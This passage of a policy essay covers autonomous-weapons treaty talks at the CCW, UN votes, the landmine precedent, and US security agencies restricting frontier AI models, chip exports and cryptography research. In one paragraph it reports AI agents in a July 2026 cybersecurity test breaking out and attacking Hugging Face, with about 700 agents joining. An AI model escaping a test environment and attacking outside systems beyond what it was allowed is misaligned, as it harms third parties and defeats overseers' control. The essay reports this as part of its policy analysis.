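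Personal connections also give defence companies access. In 2019, 14 of the largest contractors employed 1,718 former Pentagon officials who had held senior or acquisition posts, according to GAO. Many know the subject well, and hiring them is not proof of improper influence. But a committee that consults both the Pentagon and its contractors may hear from people with similar careers and count them as separate sources.

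AI companies do not all want the same regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Total AI industry spending is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on a particular vote.

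Poll results on these questions depend heavily on wording. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the override of state laws, commissioned YouGov polls in which Americans rejected the idea by about three to one. A question that mentioned China might well have produced a closer result. Michael Horowitz tested a similar effect for autonomous weapons in two survey experiments in 2016, before he took charge of the Pentagon's policy on them. Americans were significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

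Those results suggest that the race argument can change opinions about weapons, although Zhang and Dafoe later found little effect from messages about an AI arms race in general. The different questions may explain this, because respondents can picture an enemy's robot more easily than a national lead in AI. Neither study surveyed legislators. To show that military pressure changed a limit, a researcher would need dated copies of the successive drafts and of the Pentagon's letters about them, but Congress does not normally publish the letters.

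## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A limit that Congress writes binds only American forces. Since 2014, governments that want rules on autonomous weapons for every army have sought them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision.

### How one objection stops a text

The CCW is a framework treaty whose limits are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. To add a protocol on autonomous weapons, the members would have to agree to negotiate one and later adopt the result. They take both decisions by consensus. The chair reads out a proposal, and it passes if no delegation objects. If one objects, the proposal fails, even if the other 127 support it.

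The rule also affects drafting, because a chair who expects a state to object to certain words will often remove them before the final meeting. The state can therefore change a text without blocking it in public. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports criticism that the practice gives unwilling states a "de facto veto". The CCW's newest protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

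A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States or Russia could let one pass and not join. They may still want to block it, because allies that join may refuse to fight alongside forces that use a banned weapon. Courts may also eventually treat a widely accepted rule as customary law, which can bind countries outside the treaty.

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a binding treaty without the most capable states would "hardly be considered effective", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

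### From 2014 to 2026

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. A review conference in December 2021 failed to start treaty talks, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blamed major military powers. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its text in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The next review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, ran into 21 November.

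### What the governments want

Delegates set out their positions at the preparatory meeting, a week after adopting the text. The Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions and said that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The American delegate praised the text but asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, probably several years with more meetings each year. The delegate also proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

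In a very short statement, China supported developing rules under a mandate everyone could accept. India called the text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" but wanted the group to go on deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technology. Israel was also willing to continue discussions, and stressed that the text did not settle what form any rules would take. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, had gone further on 4 September, when its delegate said that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

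Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and attends as an observer, told the meeting that the group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". France said it could accept a negotiating mandate, but was willing to work on one that everyone supported.

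### Four reasons against a treaty

One argument against a treaty is that existing law is enough, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm, whatever the weapon. If so, a treaty would add little and might state the rules wrongly. But the existing rules are much more detailed about whom an army may attack than about how well a commander must understand a machine before releasing it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and an autonomous weapon may reach it after it has gone back to carrying passengers. The law forbids that strike, but no specific rule stops a commander from sending a machine after targets whose status can change so quickly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)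 therefore proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would be a new rule, so whether existing law is enough depends on whether this gap matters.

The objection that definitions are premature was stronger before September 2026, when the group agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons. The American delegate said that such an agreement had "long eluded us". The description depends on whether a weapon can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, not on what its designers intended. By the chair's reading, it covers a weapon that searches for any tank of a certain model, but it may not cover one that attacks a particular formation chosen by officers. India is right that the technology is moving fast, and the members can still change the wording, but they now have a common starting point.

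Autonomous weapons may spare civilians, because a machine does not fire out of fear or exhaustion and might tell a tank from a lorry more reliably than a soldier under attack. The United States has long made this case, as Farge reported in 2021 in *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*. Russia's delegate also claimed large humanitarian advantages in September, but gave no figures. Even if the claim is true, it counts only against a complete ban, not against a ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, because nobody can show that such weapons are precise.

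Delegates in Geneva seldom say openly that rivals would not comply with a ban on autonomous weapons. India came close when it said that states "inhabit different security realities", but neither the American nor the Russian delegate mentioned cheating in that debate. The objection is serious because a ban would be hard to verify. But a government that worried only about cheating could still propose a treaty that takes effect once its main rivals have joined. The United States and Russia both resist a binding text, so neither has to find out whether the other would sign.

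### China's narrow ban

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese working paper from that month gave such weapons five features:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets.
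5. They learn for themselves and gain abilities beyond what people expected.

A ban limited to weapons with all five features would still allow a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without human approval. The drone would lack the third feature if its operator could recall it, the fourth if it attacked only tanks, and the fifth if its software stayed the same during a mission. The ban would cover only weapons that no sensible commander would want, because nobody could call them off, and that are already unlawful, because they attack indiscriminately. China could therefore accept it without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

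A 2022 Chinese paper made the approach more explicit. It called weapons with these features unacceptable but accepted highly autonomous ones if people could suspend them at any time. The September 2026 description is much broader, since it does not require a weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate. China joined the consensus on it, which is a real change in its position. But the text does not forbid everything it describes, so China has not agreed to ban more than before.

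### What the September text lost

The wording changed considerably in the last nine months of drafting. The table compares the group's draft of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with the adopted text as delegates and observers have described it. Entries from the July 2026 draft are marked.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | No such prohibition |
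| Making and selling | States "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed |
| Reliability | July: weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four requirements removed |
| Later changes | Legal review of significant modifications | Removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Stages covered | "Design, development, and use" | References to design and development removed |
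| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

By July, according to the ICRC, the draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and it contained no ban on weapons designed to target people.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, on the last day, diplomats worried the two countries would prevent any agreement. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. None of these sources matches each deletion to a country, and the group negotiated the main paragraphs on human control in an informal evening session, so the public record supports only a general charge against the two countries.

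It does explain two of the changes. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on making and selling weapons because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript for 3 September. The American delegate said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review later changes to a weapon. The Pentagon's directive already requires new reviews after some changes, so the United States was unwilling to settle internationally something it already does at home.

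The most important deletion is the prohibition on unpredictable effects, which Brazil and the ICRC see as part of existing law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks whose effects an army cannot limit as the protocol requires. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have never joined that protocol, which gives them a legal reason to avoid repeating its language. Even so, the deletion weakens the argument that existing law is enough, because a prohibition that already exists should be easy to write down. If existing law does not forbid using an autonomous weapon with unpredictable effects, there is a gap for a treaty to fill.

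The new word order may also matter, because in "control and human judgment" the word "human" describes only the judgment. A lawyer could argue that a weapon's software can supply the control if an officer used judgment before launch. Human Rights Watch still reads the text as requiring human control, and the chair's explanations would support that reading. The adopted text keeps some useful points, including that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that states should reduce bias in these systems.

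### The compromise of November 2026

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the review conference's committee on the subject, proposed a mandate on 23 October. It would have given states 15 days of meetings in 2027 and 15 in 2028 to negotiate a "draft protocol". The seven leading treaty supporters wanted 25 days and a finished draft in 2027. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

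On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The members will not decide whether it should be binding until they have drafted it. Treaty supporters got Peru's timetable but lost the word "protocol" and the promise of a negotiation. The United States accepted a much shorter schedule than it wanted but kept a nonbinding result possible. Its delegate had already spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument" in September, so agreeing to "elaborate" was a small concession.

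Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Both views are reasonable. Two years of drafting could turn the September text's general principles into detailed rules, but the consensus rule will still let any state block a treaty when the members decide on legal force in 2028.

### What the votes show

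The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so its votes show states' positions that decisions by consensus don't record. The 2023 and 2024 figures below are from the full assembly, and the later ones are from its disarmament committee, where all member states can also vote.

| Vote | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on states' views | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11 |
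| December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| November 2025 | A finished set of elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5, including Russia and the United States | 8 |
| October 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9 |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the last two. The later resolutions called for more, which may partly explain the change. But a new president had also taken office, and American opposition to international AI rules grew stronger in other forums too.

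The large majorities overstate support for a treaty, because governments take on no obligation by voting for a resolution and the "instrument" in the 2026 text could be nonbinding. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. At the November conference, the group recorded 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of those 98 might not join the resulting treaty. But so many governments want to begin negotiating that the lack of a mandate clearly reflects the consensus rule rather than an even split of opinion.

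Declarations on military AI are easier for states to accept than binding limits because they have no legal force. The American declaration of 2023 is one example, and a series of summits on responsible military AI has produced others. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's statement, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the statement and China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed.

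### Does capacity explain refusal?

Chesterman observes that willingness to accept even nonbinding commitments "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". The votes roughly fit this pattern. The United States, Russia and Israel, all leading developers of military drones and robots, voted no in 2026. Türkiye also makes such weapons and opposes a treaty. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, which lead the countries in favor of a treaty, would give up little under one.

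There are exceptions. France, Germany, Britain and South Korea have advanced arms industries, yet all four signed at A Coruña, and France was open to treaty negotiations. Ukraine signed while fighting a war with drones that can finish an attack without their operators. The United States wrote its own nonbinding declaration when it was already the strongest military power. Conversely, Belarus has a modest arms industry but votes with its ally Russia. Most of the 50 countries that did not sign at A Coruña could not field advanced autonomous weapons soon, so capacity does not explain why so few countries signed.

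Changes over time are even harder for the theory to explain. The American government changed between the votes of 2024 and 2025, but American capacity did not jump. Capacity is also hard to separate from danger, because countries with powerful enemies tend to build powerful weapons. Chesterman's observation describes the main divide well but explains it less well, since alliances, threats and the party in office also affect what a government will sign.

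### The landmine treaty

States blocked by a veto can negotiate elsewhere. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the next year. The final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and refused to sign when it did not get them. That December, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

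The treaty still had a substantial effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade in them has almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from about 50 to around a dozen. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because of clearance work and wars ending, but have since risen to more than 6,000 a year. The stigma also affected countries outside the treaty. The United States has hardly used such mines since 1991, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of not using them outside the Korean peninsula.

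The mine ban treaty could not stop Russia, a non-member, from laying mines across Ukraine. The five members that gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 all border Russia. None is a great military power, so their withdrawals suggest that fear of a neighbour can matter as much as the capacity to build weapons. About 160 states remain in the treaty, most of them far from such a threat. A ban without the largest military powers seems to last except where members most expect to fight a non-member.

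Autonomous weapons would be harder to limit by treaty than mines were. Mines were cheap and rarely decisive for a great power, and an inspector could count them in a warehouse. Drones that choose their own targets are becoming central to how armies plan to fight, and a software update could turn a permitted drone into a banned one. A treaty made outside the CCW would also begin without many of the states that build autonomous weapons.

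The General Assembly offers a route with more participants. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it. In 2019 the first Trump administration announced that the country would not do so.

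South Africa, which wants negotiations on autonomous weapons, and India, which is wary of them, both warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. Treaty supporters therefore have reason to use the two years in Geneva, where they can at least get the military powers to comment on detailed rules. If a veto follows in 2028, they could take the draft to another forum. The resulting treaty would not stop the United States or Russia from building or using autonomous weapons, but it could keep its members from buying those weapons and make it awkward for members' allies to use them in joint operations.

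## When security agencies ask for restraint

The US government voted against treaty talks on autonomous weapons in the same year that it made an American company withdraw its two most advanced AI models. That year it also asked another company to limit a release and reportedly asked several to pause research on code-breaking. Officials can want others to slow down while wanting their own side to move fast. These cases are relevant to binding limits only if the officials also accept restraint on themselves.

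### An invitation to test models early

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. Fudan University describes it as an important case in Washington's debate about cyber risk. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells the director of the NSA to decide, partly using secret tests, which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and can let officials help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

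JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days of government access as coming before public release, but the order's text places them before release to the trusted partners. If a company then gave its partners a month with the model, the government would see it two months before the public.

The order requires nothing of developers. It disclaims mandatory licensing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over fears for American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Fear of losing the AI race therefore shortened even a voluntary review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still finds "significant institutional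 architecture" in the order, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. Congress could later make the same process compulsory.

### Two models withdrawn, one held back

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were now under mandatory export controls, which covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Fudan University reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and feared that military or intelligence users in China and Russia might get the models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

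A company has little chance of challenging such an order in time. The act exempts export controls from the law under which businesses usually sue regulators, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated free speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The case suggests that judges can review export controls on software, but that the review takes years.

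Reports conflict on whether the withdrawal also limited the government's own use. Fudan University, citing Breaking Defense, says the NSA kept using the older Mythos Preview. Defense One (2026) reported an official's account that the agency's red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos. They had permission to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Both accounts could be true if other parts of the NSA had separate permission. Even if the red teams lost access, this looks like a side effect, since Lutnick's stated concern was foreign users.

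Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, requested but did not order that OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed but told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

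OpenAI was already working with officials before Anthropic's withdrawal, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. But Altman also discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Lutnick had shut down a competitor's products 12 days earlier. Altman could legally have refused, though he had good reason not to. According to The Information, he told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly.

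### Secret rules after the agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that by early August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that neither side would publish. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and technology companies were proposing ideas that would keep their federal contracts in place.

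The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore does not know which activities it restricts, for how long, or what happens to a company that ignores it. Members of Congress can hardly judge whether the measures are adequate without reading them.

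Some companies have seen the rules in a preview, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of it. This lets the largest companies prepare for a test that their small competitors have never seen. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the rules to be published.

The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of the officials' caution, but he does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were dangerous or whether similar models got through.

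The review is also not clearly independent. The Commerce Department's testing centre was meant to be separate from the White House. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

The government has sound reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. A full account of how agents escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack. But general duties, such as isolating test systems from the internet or reporting a break-in within a day, give an attacker nothing useful. The government could publish the duties and keep the technical details in a secret annex.

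### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that would take computers impossibly long to solve. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in part of the internet's encryption. They did not break RSA-2048, the standard behind most secure websites, according to sources quoted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 2 December the NSA announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, according to *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026). The agency urged a faster move to "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics.

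The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Reuters reported that the NSA had also asked Google. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Reuters account, which says Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". None of these reports gives an end date for the request or mentions a legal power behind it.

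On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). All the accounts of a request rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. But several news organisations separately reached similar conclusions, so officials probably did ask for something like a pause.

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December did not confirm a request or announce a pause. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and that they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years ahead of their previous target. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's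 view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes coordination with security agencies over when to disclose a dangerous finding, but she objects to slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also doesn't think mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument has long been conventional among cryptographers.

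A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that data must stay secret for *x* years, that replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and that an adversary will be able to break it in *z* years. An adversary can copy the data now and read it later, so the data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If records must stay secret for five years and replacing their encryption takes two, they are safe only if an adversary needs at least seven years to break the current encryption. A pause in American research helps if it lengthens that time, *z*. It would if China's best route to a breakthrough were to steal one from an American laboratory, which VandeHei reports as a fear among intelligence officials. If Chinese researchers would find the same weakness at the same time anyway, the pause would not change *z*, and defenders might learn of the danger later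 and be slower to replace the encryption.

The NSA has reportedly proposed rules that go beyond a pause. They would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, reduce ordinary AI users' ability to look for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at important findings. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

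Early access is also awkward because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only after the tool that exploited it had leaked. Criminals and foreign governments then used the leaked tool, including in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Early access lets the agency warn defenders sooner but does not require it to. The reported pause would not stop the NSA's own research either. Faisal writes that the agency has spent months testing encryption standards with AI and has kept the results secret.

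### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

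The statement has no end date, but it also has no legal force. The Senate did not vote on it, no court could enforce it, and a later president could abandon it without notice. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether the statement is true.

Even so, the statement restrains the governments that made it. American commanders supported the principle. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US nuclear forces, had said a few weeks earlier that AI should inform nuclear decisions but never make them. The promise was easier to support because it required little sacrifice. A leader who lets a machine launch missiles gives up control of the most important decision in a war, and a country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike has less need to respond within minutes. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that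 warns of an attack, as does the ban in the Senate committee's defence bill.

### Chip controls: restraint for a rival

The largest limit that American security officials have imposed on AI applies to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The department said it wanted to stop China's military from using them to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, and to prevent their use in surveillance. Three weeks earlier Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The policy also follows the race argument, but it slows China down instead of speeding up the United States.

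The rules score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. From October 2023, a chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400.

The Trump administration has changed these limits several times. It restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In August it agreed to license sales for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule made chips that score below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case approval, with conditions such as independent testing and safeguards against military use.

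Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and pay for American research. That may be right, but Washington's share of the price doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army. If the danger was serious enough to justify the original ban, the revenue is a poor reason to relax it. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales, as it can with arms exports.

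### Who the restraint binds

The cases look different once the limits on companies and rivals are separated from limits on the government:

| Restraint | Binding on the government? | Public? | Open to review? | Covers the government's own use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and GPT-5.6 request | Officials must follow the order, but the president can cancel it | The order is; the request emerged through the press | The request left no formal decision to challenge | No |
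| Withdrawal of the two Anthropic models | No | Known mainly from press reports | Courts can do little; Congress can change the law | Not by design, though NSA red teams reportedly lost access |
| Framework of August 2026 | Unknown | No | Lawmakers have not been able to rely on a published text | Unknown |
| Cryptography request | No | No; the NSA disputes the reports | No formal order to challenge | No; the NSA does its own research |
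| Nuclear statement | Politically, not legally | Yes | No court; Congress could write it into law | Yes |
| Chip controls | No; officials can relax them | Rules yes, individual licences no | Courts can do little; Congress can change the law | No |

Where the terms are known, officials mostly limited who else could have a capability and kept their own access to it. They did both in June 2026. Three days after the order on testing, Trump directed agencies in NSPM-11 to get cutting-edge models to their staff faster, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The NSA, which decides which models need special care, was also pushing to adopt AI faster that summer, according to Defense One (2026). NSA official Tim Kosiba said people would always check whether the agency's use of AI was lawful.

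These cases are roughly what one would expect from agencies whose job is to keep an advantage and deny it to enemies. They show that the agencies do not always prefer speed, but they are weak evidence that the agencies would accept a binding limit. The nuclear statement fits the pattern least, because it is public and applies to the governments that made it, but it is also among the easiest to abandon. The export control, the strongest legal power in these cases, applied to a company.

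### The case for discretion

Officials have good reasons to want room to act on their own judgement. A model that can attack hospitals or power stations may do harm within hours of its release, whereas Congress has spent more than three years on the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Explaining in public why a model or an encryption method is dangerous may show attackers where to look. The science is also uncertain, so legislators who had set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities in early 2026 would have been guessing, and a bad guess in a statute is hard to correct. Lutnick, by contrast, could lift his restriction after 19 days. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only part of government with the skills and staff to test the best models for such dangers.

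The same freedom lets officials drop a restraint when it becomes inconvenient, as they did with the chip sales, or apply it unevenly. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received only a request about a model of similar ability. The reason may be innocent, since Anthropic's models were already in use and OpenAI's was not. But Anthropic was also suing the administration over its supply-chain designations, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a grudge. In September the White House asked both companies to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This protects American networks but delays testing by people outside the US government.

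Officials need this freedom most in the first days of an emergency. After that, a law can require them to justify a restriction without publishing the secret behind it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can bar an inventor from disclosing a patent application, but it must renew the order every year, and the inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it within months, after he protested publicly.

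A comparable law for AI could let officials hold back a model for 30 days on their own authority and then require approval from a judge with access to secret evidence. The FISA Court already works in secret. Unlike a surveillance target, an AI company would know about the restriction and could send its own cleared experts to argue against it. The judge would still depend heavily on the NSA's technical advice but could refuse approval, and the agency would have to give its reasons in writing and defend them.
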